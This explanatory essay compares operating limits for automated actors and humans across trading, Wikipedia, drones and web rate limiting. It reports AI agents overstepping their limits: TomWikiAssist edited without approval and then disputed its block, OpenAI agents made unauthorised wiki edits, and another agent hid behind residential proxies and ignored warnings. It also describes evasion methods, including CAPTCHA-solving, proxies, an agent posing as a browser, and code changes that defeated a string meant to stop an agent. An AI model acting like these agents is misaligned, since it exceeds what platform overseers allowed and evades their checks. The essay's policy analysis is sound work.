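# Should automated agents face different operating limits than humans in the same system?

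## Rules that treat automated actors differently

An automated actor is software or a machine that chooses or carries out actions in a system without a person deciding each one. Examples include trading programs, web crawlers, self-flying drones and credit-scoring software, all of which work in systems that people also use. The operators and regulators of those systems often set tighter rules for automated actors than for people doing the same job.

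An investor in India can place a market order, which the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) defines as an order to trade at the best price obtainable at that moment. Algorithms, however, cannot use this order type, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025).

MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* lists hourly caps on requests to Wikipedia's programming interfaces. A reader using a browser without logging in may trigger up to 1,000 requests an hour, for instance by typing in the search bar, while a script identified only by its IP address may make up to 500.

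Under eCFR's *§ 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, a small drone in the United States must give way to a helicopter and may not pass over, under or ahead of it unless well clear. The drone must give way even if the helicopter comes up from behind, according to ASSURE's *Right-of-way Rules*, whereas between two crewed aircraft the one overtaking gives way.

Under the European Union's new consumer credit directive, an applicant who is refused credit can demand human intervention from the lender if software helped to assess their creditworthiness, according to the European Parliament's summary. The clause does not cover applicants whom a loan officer assessed without software.

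### Asymmetric limits, neutral limits and thresholds

All four rules are operating limits, which govern how fast, how much, where and with whose approval an actor already admitted to a system may act. Excluding an actor from a system or a task is a separate matter. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports an example of exclusion from a task. Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that the encyclopedia does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing articles.

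India's ban on market orders from software is an asymmetric limit, one that binds only automated actors or binds them more tightly than humans. A neutral limit is worded the same for everyone, even if only machines reach it in practice. For example, the Indian broker Zerodha applies the same limit of ten orders a second to the interface that customers' programs use and to Kite, its trading app, according to its *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations*. Nobody places orders that fast by hand, so the cap affects only software.

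The US Securities and Exchange Commission applies both a neutral cap and an asymmetric rule to EDGAR, its public database of company filings. Under the cap that the SEC (2021) announced, "a user or application" that sends more than ten requests a second may briefly lose access. The agency said openly that the cap was aimed at automated searches, and it did not expect individuals to notice. The asymmetric rule is in SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data*, which forbids automated tools to crawl the site. It also asks users to write efficient scripts, so programmers have to work out which scripts count as crawlers.

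A threshold rule applies extra duties above a measured level of activity. *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August* (Tiwari, 2025) reports that Indian investors who write their own trading algorithms must register them with the exchange only if they exceed ten orders a second. Zerodha uses the same figure as a ceiling for everybody, whereas the exchange's threshold counts only orders from algorithms. Programs that stay under the threshold are still treated differently from people, because NSE classes every order that arrives through a client's programming interface as algorithmic and requires a tag on it.

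A limit that applies equally to humans and automated agents may still affect them differently, depending on how high it is set. Most Wikimedia projects limit logged-out users to eight edits a minute, which a person quickly correcting typos could reach.

Some asymmetric limits depend on something other than automation. Wikimedia (the foundation that hosts Wikipedia) allows a logged-in bot 10,000 requests an hour, ten times the allowance of an anonymous browser, and sets a still higher limit for bots that the volunteer community has approved. The script in the example above faces a lower limit largely because it is anonymous. The drone rule is as strict for a small drone that a person steers by hand as for one on autopilot, so the trait that triggers it is the lack of a pilot on board. Both rules rest on a proxy, an easily observed trait used in place of the risk itself.

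### The forms that asymmetric limits take

Caps are the most familiar form. Wikimedia's hourly allowances are rate limits, which cap the number of actions or requests in a period. Other caps limit how much one person may run at once. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), nobody may act as remote pilot for more than one small drone at the same time. In Germany, traders must keep an appropriate order-to-trade ratio (the number of orders they send, change or cancel, divided by the number of trades they make), and exchanges must charge extra for excessive use of their systems. *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* (2020), a guide from the German financial supervisor BaFin, explains that these rules exist because a burst of orders can overload a trading system and one algorithm's reaction can set off others. The ratio and the fee come from a statute named after high-frequency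 trading, but as BaFin describes them, they apply to trading participants generally and so are neutral limits in their wording.

A second form of rule confines the machine to certain places or conditions. Small drones in the United States have to stay within sight of their crew. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a rule to allow routine flights beyond that range was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. India's exchange requires retail trading strategies to run on the broker's own servers, except that investors who write their own code may run it at home from a fixed internet address. The ban on market orders also confines software to a band of prices. Kotak Neo converts a program's market order into a limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better, according to the broker's *Are market orders allowed on Trade API?* It sets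 that price within 2% of the last trade for shares under 100 rupees and within 0.5% for those above 500.

Automated actors that need prior approval must often identify themselves as well. Anyone may edit most Wikipedia articles without asking, but under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot's operator should first show that the bot is harmless and useful, does not waste resources, and performs only tasks on which editors agree. The operator must also label the bot's account page and disclose whether the bot runs unassisted, when, and at what rate. German law requires authorisation for high-frequency trading and a flag on every algorithmic order.

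A flag that marks an actor as automated prevents harm only by making limits enforceable, and it is difficult to get operators to use one. In the March 2026 announcement reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation estimated that unidentified requests made up around 33% of its API traffic. To encourage identification, it set low limits for these requests and promised higher ones to developers who identified themselves.

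A duty to give way, like the drone's, restricts an automated actor only when it encounters a human one. Wikimedia's stated aim of "preferential access for human and mission-oriented traffic" is a looser version of the same idea, applied to server capacity instead of airspace.

Kill switches and circuit breakers stop activity after something has gone wrong. A kill switch immediately stops one automated actor or a group of them. India's exchange has one that can halt a specific algorithm, according to the compliance firm SecMark's summary, *NSE Circular on : Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. The switch depends on the tags, since an exchange that cannot tell one algorithm's orders from another's can only stop every algorithm. A circuit breaker pauses a whole market after prices move by a set amount. It binds every participant, so it is a neutral limit, although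 BaFin lists it among the remedies for algorithmic risk.

Finally, human review rules require that a person approve, check or be able to overturn an automated decision. The credit directive dates from October 2023 and was implemented on 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. It adds to an older provision in the EU's general data protection law. That provision, quoted in the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, gives people affected by certain automated decisions at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the outcome. Such a rule doesn't limit how fast or how often a lender's software makes decisions, and it adds work for the lender only afterwards, if the applicant asks.

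### Three questions to put to any such limit

Arguments about these rules often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a limit reduces harm, whether anything justifies treating automated actors differently from humans, and whether the limit carries over to AI agents, which are automated actors that use an AI model to plan and take a series of actions towards a given goal.

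Comparing a system before and after a limit takes effect can, in principle, show whether the limit reduces harm, but not whether it should apply only to machines. Suppose the Indian ban on market orders does spare investors from buying at absurd prices in a thin market. A market order is just as dangerous in that market when a person enters it. To justify stopping only the software, the exchange needs a further reason, such as that a person glances at the price first, or that a faulty program will send the same bad order 200 times. Without such a reason, the ban could reduce harm and still be arbitrary.

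Treating machines and people differently is therefore justified only if their acts differ in a relevant way, which may not be obvious. Wikimedia's engineers found that human readers' requests often end at a cache, a nearby store of popular pages, while bots' requests more often go through to the main data centres, which cost more to run. In 2025 bots made about 35% of page views and at least 65% of this expensive traffic, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. On those figures, a bot's page view was more than three times as likely as a person's to be expensive. That is a good reason to treat the average bot differently, but a weaker reason to treat every bot differently, because a neutral limit on requests that miss the cache, if practical to run, would target the cost directly without restricting bots that read only popular pages.

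A rule that treats automated actors differently can also be well justified but have no effect. For example, it is reasonable to require human review only for automated loan decisions, because applicants can argue with a loan officer but not with a score. But the review changes nothing if the employee who conducts it merely reads the score back.

A limit that works for the machines it was written for may still fit AI agents badly. In October 2026, Wikimedia linked agents from the AI company OpenAI to an outage (Holt, 2026, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*). It also attributed unauthorised actions on its platforms to them, including edits to wikis (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). A rate limit addresses overload, but not unauthorised edits, which an agent can make at the pace of a person typing. Prior approval seems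 more suitable, but Wikipedia's version asks the operator to describe the bot's task in advance. That works for a script that fixes broken links every night, but less well for an agent that is given a goal and works out its own steps, because the operator may not know beforehand that editing Wikipedia will be one of them.

Automated agents are being compared here with humans in the same system, who also make mistakes. BaFin fined Citigroup Global Markets Europe after one of its traders made a manual input error that led to orders disrupting the market. A person made the mistake, but BaFin's complaint was that the firm's system had failed to detect it, and the law requires such controls of firms that engage in algorithmic trading. A count of "machine incidents" might therefore include the case or leave it out.

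The comparison also depends on whether errors are counted per order or per day. Suppose a program garbles one order in a million and a trader garbles one in ten thousand. The program is a hundred times safer per order. But if it sends ten million orders a day and the trader sends a hundred, the program produces ten bad orders a day, while the trader produces one every hundred days. The error rate per order is relevant to deciding whether software should handle orders at all, and the daily total is relevant to setting a cap.

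## Who counts as an automated actor, and how they are identified

Setting different limits for humans and machines requires deciding which actors count as machines. A program that trades overnight unattended is easy to classify, and so is a person typing an order. People who use software to find trades or to fill in, check and send orders are harder. Rule-makers have drawn the line based on what the software decides, how it connects and how fast it acts, or whether its operator has permission, so the same person can count as a human under one rule and a machine under another.

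### Three ways to draw the line

European Union securities law classifies trading as algorithmic by what the software does. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and in what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, interprets this broadly in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), where one parameter set by software is enough. Software that only passes a finished order to an exchange, or processes the trade afterwards, falls outside the definition. So does a tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that no algorithm then executes the order.

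ESMA applies the definition even when a trader authorises every order before it goes out, because software still chose the price or the quantity. On its reading, a firm falls outside the definition only if people determine every parameter. Some firms may object that authorising an order is human intervention, and that ESMA's reading gives the words "limited or no human intervention" little effect. They could still contest it, since the briefing is not binding. ESMA's reason is that the risk comes from the parameters that software sets, and a trader's approval does not correct a mispriced order.

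A drawback of this broad definition is that it may cover nearly every professional firm. ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Firms that meet the definition must test their algorithms and apply controls to orders before they reach the market, among other duties. If nearly every professional firm is covered, these are in effect the ordinary rules of professional trading, with a small exemption for orders typed by hand.

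India's rules for retail investors identify automated trading by the route an order takes and the rate at which orders arrive. SEBI, the country's securities regulator, created the registration threshold for home-made algorithms in its circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). The threshold is now ten orders a second. The rules were due to start in August 2025, but SEBI postponed the date twice, the second time because most brokers needed longer to change their systems (SEBI, 2025). The rules have applied to all brokers only since 1 April 2026.

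The threshold of ten orders a second determines whether a program must be registered and which kind of tag its orders carry. NSE requires a tag on every order from a client's programming interface (API), however slow, although SEBI's circular describes the threshold as one "for categorization as an Algo", which suggests that slower orders are not algorithmic. According to Zerodha, orders from an unregistered program carry a generic identifier, and a registered program gets its own. The owner of a script that places one order a week still needs a fixed internet address. The exemption from registration covers only programs that investors write themselves, so those sold by vendors need registration at any speed.

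NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025) sets out the codes that identify algorithmic orders. The first twelve digits show the order's route: twelve ones for a broker's internet platform, twelve threes for its mobile platform, and twelve fours for a client's API. A thirteenth digit shows whether the order is algorithmic. Orders from the internet and mobile platforms must carry a non-algorithmic digit, on the condition that the investor enters every attribute by hand, while orders from a client's API must carry an algorithmic one.

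Classifying orders by route is easy, since nobody has to find out what the software decided, but it is accurate only where the route matches the degree of automation. An order from the internet platform may carry a digit that means "batch upload", so an investor who uploads a file of 200 orders can count as manual while one whose script sends a single order counts as algorithmic. According to Zerodha, retail traders also automated their orders before the new rules, using Excel macros and scripts that operated the broker's web platform. A script that fills in the web form and presses the button would produce an order coded as manual, unless the broker noticed.

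Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, gives three reasons for treating bots differently from people: they can edit far faster, each of their edits receives less scrutiny, and a malfunction may cause severe disruption. An operator must therefore request approval for each task and state precisely what the bot will do. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically experienced volunteers, typically allows a short trial in which the operator checks the edits and repairs any damage. The group then approves or declines the task. By convention, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, and except on the most urgent tasks it should run slowly enough for people to review its work. Unsupervised bots should not normally correct spelling, because whether a word is misspelled often depends on context. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval.

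Wikipedia's bot policy loosely defines a bot as software that needs no further human decisions once launched, and lets the approvals group settle doubtful cases. It also covers people who edit like bots. If rapid or large-scale edits defy consensus, or contain errors that an attentive person would not make, the editor must stop or risk a block, whether a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person made them. Editing quickly is not an offence in itself. Wikipedia thus applies the same limit on disruptive editing to everyone, but requires only bot operators to ask first.

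### Mixed cases

The three approaches give different answers when a person and a program share the work.

| Case | EU securities law | Indian retail rules | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person starts a script, which then acts alone | Algorithmic if the script sets any parameter, even just the timing | Algorithmic if sent through an API; registration only above ten orders a second | A bot, which needs approval for its task |
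| A person accepts every suggestion the software makes | Human if the software only points out opportunities; algorithmic if it fills in the price or quantity | Manual if the person types the order into the broker's platform; algorithmic if it goes through an API | Assisted editing, unless speed or volume makes it bot-like |
| Software prepares everything and waits for one click | Algorithmic | Algorithmic through an API; elsewhere a pre-filled order does not fit the description of manual entry | Assisted editing in principle; the approvals group decides if in doubt |

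People who accept every suggestion are the hardest to classify. A trader who follows every tip on a screen leaves the judgement to software, but counts as human in both markets if the software supplies only the idea and the trader types in the order. In the EU, a trader who thinks hard about each purchase but lets a program choose the quantity counts as algorithmic. Supervisors can tell from records who or what entered a number, but not how much thought went into it. Wikipedia looks for errors that an attentive person would have caught, which comes closer to measuring attention but works only after the errors have been made.

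How much a person's approval click matters depends partly on whether the software could have acted without it. According to *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) from Libera.Chat, a network of text channels used mainly by open-source software projects, the network's policies assume that a language model may take any action allowed by its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. On that assumption, a harness that cannot send a message without the click offers protection, but an instruction telling the agent to wait for approval does not. Even with such a harness, someone who clicks 400 times an hour provides little oversight and mostly adds delay. Wikipedia accounts for this by treating assisted editing as more bot-like the faster it is and the less a human is involved.

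### Tagging algorithms in Germany

Once a rule defines automated actors, someone has to identify them. Germany tried this on a large scale with its High-Frequency Trading Act, which from April 2014 required trading firms to mark the orders that algorithms generated. A firm gives each algorithm a number and attaches it to the algorithm's orders, so that supervisors can trace a suspicious pattern to its source without the firm disclosing its code or strategy.

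Soon after the duty took effect, Karsten Hiestermann of the exchange supervisor in Hesse, the German state that is home to Frankfurt's exchanges, told a London conference, "We underestimated the difficulties and problems and the quality of surveillance suffered." Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging* reports that regulators and exchanges had agreed on seven fields to flag, including price, size and venue, but then had to discuss how to capture the whole path of a decision. One order could involve several algorithms, for instance when a client instructed a broker to run one for the client. Christian Voigt of the trading software company Fidessa said that Europe still needed a common understanding of what makes an algorithm unique.

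Many firms complied, and Hiestermann reported that between 90% and 95% of orders carried a flag. A mark that only meant "automated" would be of little use to a supervisor if nine orders in ten had it. The identifying number is more useful because it links an order to others from the same algorithm. Hesse's surveillance unit bought new technology to analyse the data. Hiestermann added that the data put staff in a position to ask questions, but that they still had to use their own judgement.

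*Evaluating Germany's Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises a later and fairly favourable assessment by Nathan Coombs, then a research fellow at the University of Edinburgh. Coombs accepts that the tags do not mirror the algorithms exactly. Traders may alter an algorithm every few weeks, and whether a firm reports the change depends on what it considers "material". But he argues that the tags give investigators a better starting point than before, and that the law strengthened the position of compliance officers, whom traders used to brush aside. The second claim draws on an interview with a compliance officer, who had an interest in the answer. Neither claim is a measurement of how much manipulation the tags exposed or deterred.

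A tag identifies an algorithm reliably only while the firm and its supervisor agree that it is still the same algorithm, and the questions from 2014 are still open. In 2026 ESMA again explained what counts as one trading strategy, because some firms group many instruments and venues into a single strategy while others claim to run thousands. It also warned that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, and it lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again.

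### Tests and credentials

An exchange can demand tags because it knows which firms send it orders. A public website usually doesn't know who its visitors are, so many sites test them instead. The most familiar test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as distorted letters or a grid of photographs, designed to be easy for people and hard for software. Current AI models can read distorted text and recognise objects in photographs, so these puzzles are now better at making automation more expensive than at proving that a visitor is human. Many sites also check indirect signs, such as mouse movements and whether a visitor's internet address belongs to a home or a data centre. Bot operators can get round the address check with residential proxies, which route traffic through household connections.

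Even a perfect test would show only that a person was present during the test. That person can pass it and then let a script take over, or solve puzzles for an agent whenever they appear.

Wikipedia's editors have tried the opposite kind of test, one that only a machine fails. They posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and makes it stop responding. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, reports that the string silenced one AI agent in March 2026 but had no effect on the same agent about a week later. An editor who searched the operator's public code found evidence that the operator had changed it in between. The string also doesn't work as a general test, because an agent built on another company's model would not react to it.

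Signed credentials let a bot prove who runs it. The operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Any program can copy the name that a well-known crawler gives for itself, but it can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The signature establishes who is responsible for a request, but not whether the request is harmless, and a missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is human.

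Credentials therefore work best where a system can turn away anyone who lacks them. SEBI forbids brokers to offer open APIs. Each connection needs a key specific to the vendor and the client, an IP address the broker has approved in advance, and two-factor authentication, so that the broker can trace every order to an investor. A public website lets people in without these credentials, and an undeclared agent can get in the same way.

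### TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026, volunteers who review new Wikipedia articles noticed that work by an account called TomWikiAssist looked machine-written. The account had edited pages on AI safety and forecasting and created several articles. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, these included "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", both methods for training or supervising AI. After editors raised the matter on 6 March, the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Claude and running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It then added a notice to its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources.

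An administrator blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. The agent had not applied for approval, and in a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) it called the block "fair". It objected to how editors had questioned it and to the string they had used against it. Its operator, an executive at a financial technology company, called the ban an overreaction. He had told the agent to edit Wikipedia but let it choose the articles, and nobody approved its edits before they went live. He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the complaints are weak evidence of what the agent would have done unprompted.

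The account broke the bot policy because automated editing needs approval and it had none. It is less clear whether editors would have caught the agent under that policy if its prose had been less recognisable. The Wikipedian reports that some editors argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that the old worry about bots was speed, and that an agent can work at a human pace and volume, as this one had.

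The case also shows how hard it is to identify who is responsible for an agent. The bot policy makes operators answer for their bots and requires a visible link between the operator's account and the bot's. TomWikiAssist instead named its alleged operator in a reply to editors. Wikipedia forbids revealing a user's identity, and the editors could not tell at that point whether the name was correct. The agent's own declaration was therefore a poor substitute for one from its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts.

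TomWikiAssist was blocked for operating without approval, and reviewers had flagged its writing before it disclosed that it was an agent. The disclosure spared editors from having to argue from style that the account was automated, but it earned no leniency, so accounts that present the agent as having suffered for its honesty are only partly right. According to ForkLog, a technology news site, Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who imposed the block, later said that the volunteers had been lucky that this agent operated openly and that others have an interest in staying hidden. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was using residential proxies and ignoring warnings. There is no evidence that its operator had learned from the first case. No one knows how many other agents editors have failed to notice.

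### The incentive to disguise

A limit that applies only to declared machines gives their operators a reason not to declare them. Suppose declaring a machine reduces an operator's profit by L per day, through lost speed, paperwork or refused tasks, and hiding it brings a penalty F with probability p per day. An operator who cares only about money will hide the machine whenever p × F is smaller than L. NSE charges brokers 10,000 rupees (about 110 US dollars) a day when algorithmic orders lack the proper tags. If a broker could save 500 rupees a day by leaving the tags off, tagging would save money only if the daily chance of detection exceeded 5%. The same incentive is at issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, which alleges that Perplexity's shopping agent poses as an ordinary browser.

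Penalties for disguise raise F, but they have to be enforceable against someone. Replacing a blocked Wikipedia account takes its owner almost no effort. SEBI avoids this difficulty by making licensed brokers responsible for the vendors whose programs connect to them, because brokers, unlike anonymous programmers, have a licence and a business to lose. It also has exchanges inspect whether brokers can tell algorithmic orders from others.

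In November 2026 NSE warned brokers and vendors against passing off ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients, the class that may run home-made algorithms from a fixed internet address. This would disguise one kind of automated trader as another, which is tempting because home-made programs are treated more lightly. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that brokers must obtain an undertaking from each such client, who confirms being eligible and gives up the right to use the exchange's complaints process over losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to do so may have to pay 5,000 rupees per client, up to a maximum of 100,000, so missing undertakings beyond the 20th add nothing to the penalty.

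Giving better access to those who declare their automation lowers L. On Wikipedia, an approved bot's account gets a flag that relaxes some technical limits and keeps its edits from cluttering the default list of recent changes. The Wikimedia Foundation similarly promises higher request limits to developers who identify themselves. India's retail traders gained legal certainty. Zerodha explains that before 2025, regulators recognised no way for them to automate their orders except through an expensive installation at the exchange itself.

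Such rewards work only if the system is willing to grant something the operator wants. The operator of a crawler that needs more requests per hour has good reason to identify it. The operator of TomWikiAssist wanted an agent to choose its own subjects, so there was no fixed task to submit for approval. Declaring the agent would probably have ended the project, so a higher speed limit would have been no incentive to declare it.

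On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline that prohibits anyone from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for light copyediting of one's own text and help with translation. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, argued for it partly on grounds of scale, saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The rule is still a neutral limit, because it binds a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph as much as an agent that submits one, so it is now pointless for an agent to pose as a person in order to publish its own prose. But agents still have a reason to hide that their text is generated, people who draft with a chatbot now do too, and editors must still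 recognise the text.

Some people run undeclared agents without trying to disguise them. Libera.Chat forbids bots to join a channel without permission from the channel's operators, but people kept deploying agents there in 2026. Several of them emailed the network's staff, and their emails suggested that they thought the policy did not apply to their software. Libera.Chat responded by drafting an addition to its FAQ. When people have misunderstood the rule, clarifying it takes less effort than imposing penalties or improving detection.

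## Speed and volume as grounds for tighter limits

Speed is a common reason to restrict automated agents more tightly than people. People notice and stop errors at human speed, whether the error is their own or a program's, and a program can perform far more actions than a person before anyone stops it. The same error therefore does more harm when a program makes it.

A simple formula shows how large the difference can be:

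worst loss before a stop = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until stopped

Suppose a wrong price costs a shop $5 per sale and the manager needs 30 minutes to spot it. The shop loses $300 if a clerk is making two sales a minute, and $30,000 if a website is making 200.

Several kinds of limit can reduce the loss from errors, though none makes errors rarer. A rate limit lowers the number of actions per minute, a cap on the size of each order or payment lowers the loss per action, and a kill switch shortens the time until the agent stops, if someone uses it promptly. A cap on a running total, such as the value of all the shares a firm holds, limits the combined effect of all three factors, so it works even if nobody knows which one has gone wrong.

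### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

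In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had filled a customer's order by sending out a series of smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In late July 2012 a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

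Seven servers then handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders on behalf of customers who already had their shares. It turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they were slow to diagnose the problem. The positions were collecting in an account that Knight used for several purposes, and staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the router went on trading while technicians searched for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

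Based on the SEC's figures, Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes and lost an average of $115 on each. A person who entered ten orders a minute and lost the same amount on each would have lost about $52,000 in those 45 minutes. Stopping Knight early would probably have saved more than the average suggests, because its trading moved prices as it went on. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

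A cap on the size of each order would hardly have helped, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. A rate limit on the whole router would have been hard to set, because the router normally handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares and needed a high allowance. A limit on the number of trades per customer order would have been more effective, because the 212 orders led to nearly 19,000 trades each on average, more than any small retail order needs. The SEC suggested a similar control that would compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

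Knight could have reduced its loss most by stopping the router sooner. It had set a $2 million limit on the account in which the positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Staff had to watch a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, including both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average pace at which those positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000. A limit that low might also have interrupted harmless trading on a busy day, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router within about a minute and a half.

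### Checks on orders before they reach the market

The United States already had a rule to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule, which requires brokers that connect directly to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. Knight's compliance department had checked that the firm's existing controls worked and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

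The market access rule covers every order, whether a trader typed it or a computer generated it, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades in person may check it by hand. If any electronic system is involved in making the trade, the checks must be automated. SEC staff justified the rule partly by how quickly automated errors compound, but did not conclude that it should apply only to automated orders.

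The European Union's version applies to firms that trade algorithmically. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards for these firms, contains controls for every factor in the formula.

| EU requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Price collars, which block orders outside a set price range | Loss per action |
| Maximum value and volume for each order | Loss per action |
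| Maximum number of messages to an exchange's order book | Actions per minute |
| A throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Total number of actions |
| Alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event | Minutes until stopped |
| A kill function that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders | Minutes until stopped |

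At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in the five seconds before an alert. The kill function cancels orders that are still waiting, but it cannot reverse completed trades, and a faulty program may send new orders. Firms therefore also need a way to shut down the algorithm itself.

Firms must have hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well, which warn traders but let them go ahead. When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, ESMA also expects the firm to check the running total of the smaller orders against the original. This check is meant to stop the algorithm from getting stuck in a loop, and it would have caught Knight's fault.

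The EU requires firms to apply these controls only to orders that involve an algorithm. But ESMA expects comparable safeguards for other orders too, including "fat finger" controls against typing mistakes, and regards full compliance with the algorithmic list as best practice. These safeguards matter because even one order entered by a person can do great damage if it is large enough, as when the Citigroup trader's input error disrupted the market. A size cap is as useful against a person's mistake as against a program's.

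Firms that have these controls do not always set them well. ESMA's 2024 review with national supervisors found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were not always robust. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, mentions firms that fail to add up a customer's messages across different connections and exchanges. A customer with 20 connections, each capped at 100 messages a second, can then send 2,000 a second.

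### How a website limits requests

Websites commonly enforce rate limits with a token bucket, a stock of permits that the server refills at a fixed rate. Each request uses one permit, and the server refuses requests when none are left. The bucket has a maximum size, so a visitor who stays away for a week cannot save up a week's worth of permits.

Take a bucket that holds ten permits, gains two a second and starts full:

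| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 second | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 seconds | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 14 seconds | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By the last row the server has had time to add 20 permits, but the bucket holds only ten. In any period of T seconds, a visitor can make at most 10 + 2T requests, or 130 in a minute. A reader whose browser sends eight requests to load a page and who then reads for a minute never reaches the limit. A script that tries to send 50 requests a second uses up its initial permits at once and is then limited to two requests a second.

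Wikipedia's software uses a similar method, the leaky bucket, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *What layers of the MediaWiki traffic stack involve rate limiting*. Each request adds to the bucket, which drains at a fixed rate, and the server refuses requests that would make the bucket overflow. With the same size and rate, the two methods accept and refuse the same requests. MediaWiki returns error code 429 to a client that exceeds its limit, usually with the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

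A token bucket works without information about whether the visitor is human. Crossref, a registry of research publications, uses a similarly neutral limit. Anyone may send its public interface five requests a second, and users who provide a valid email address may send ten, according to Crossref's *Updates to REST API rate limits*. Crossref also limits how many requests a user can have open at once, to one without an email address and five with it. This second limit matters because a complicated search can occupy a server for much longer than a simple lookup.

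### Volume without error

A crawler that works exactly as its owner intended can still do harm by using server capacity that other visitors need. An American court considered this in *eBay, Inc. vs. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (Whyte, 2000). Bidder's Edge let shoppers search eBay and other auction sites at once, and its crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. Judge Whyte recorded eBay's estimate that the crawler accounted for up to 1.53% of requests to the site, and Bidder's Edge's estimate of no more than 1.11%.

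eBay put its damages at between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months, which it calculated by charging Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of its whole system. Whyte observed that eBay had not shown that the crawler added anything to those costs or caused any disruption. eBay also compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check the prices. For the comparison to be accurate, Whyte replied, the robots would have to be invisible, make up fewer than two in every hundred customers and not get in anyone's way.

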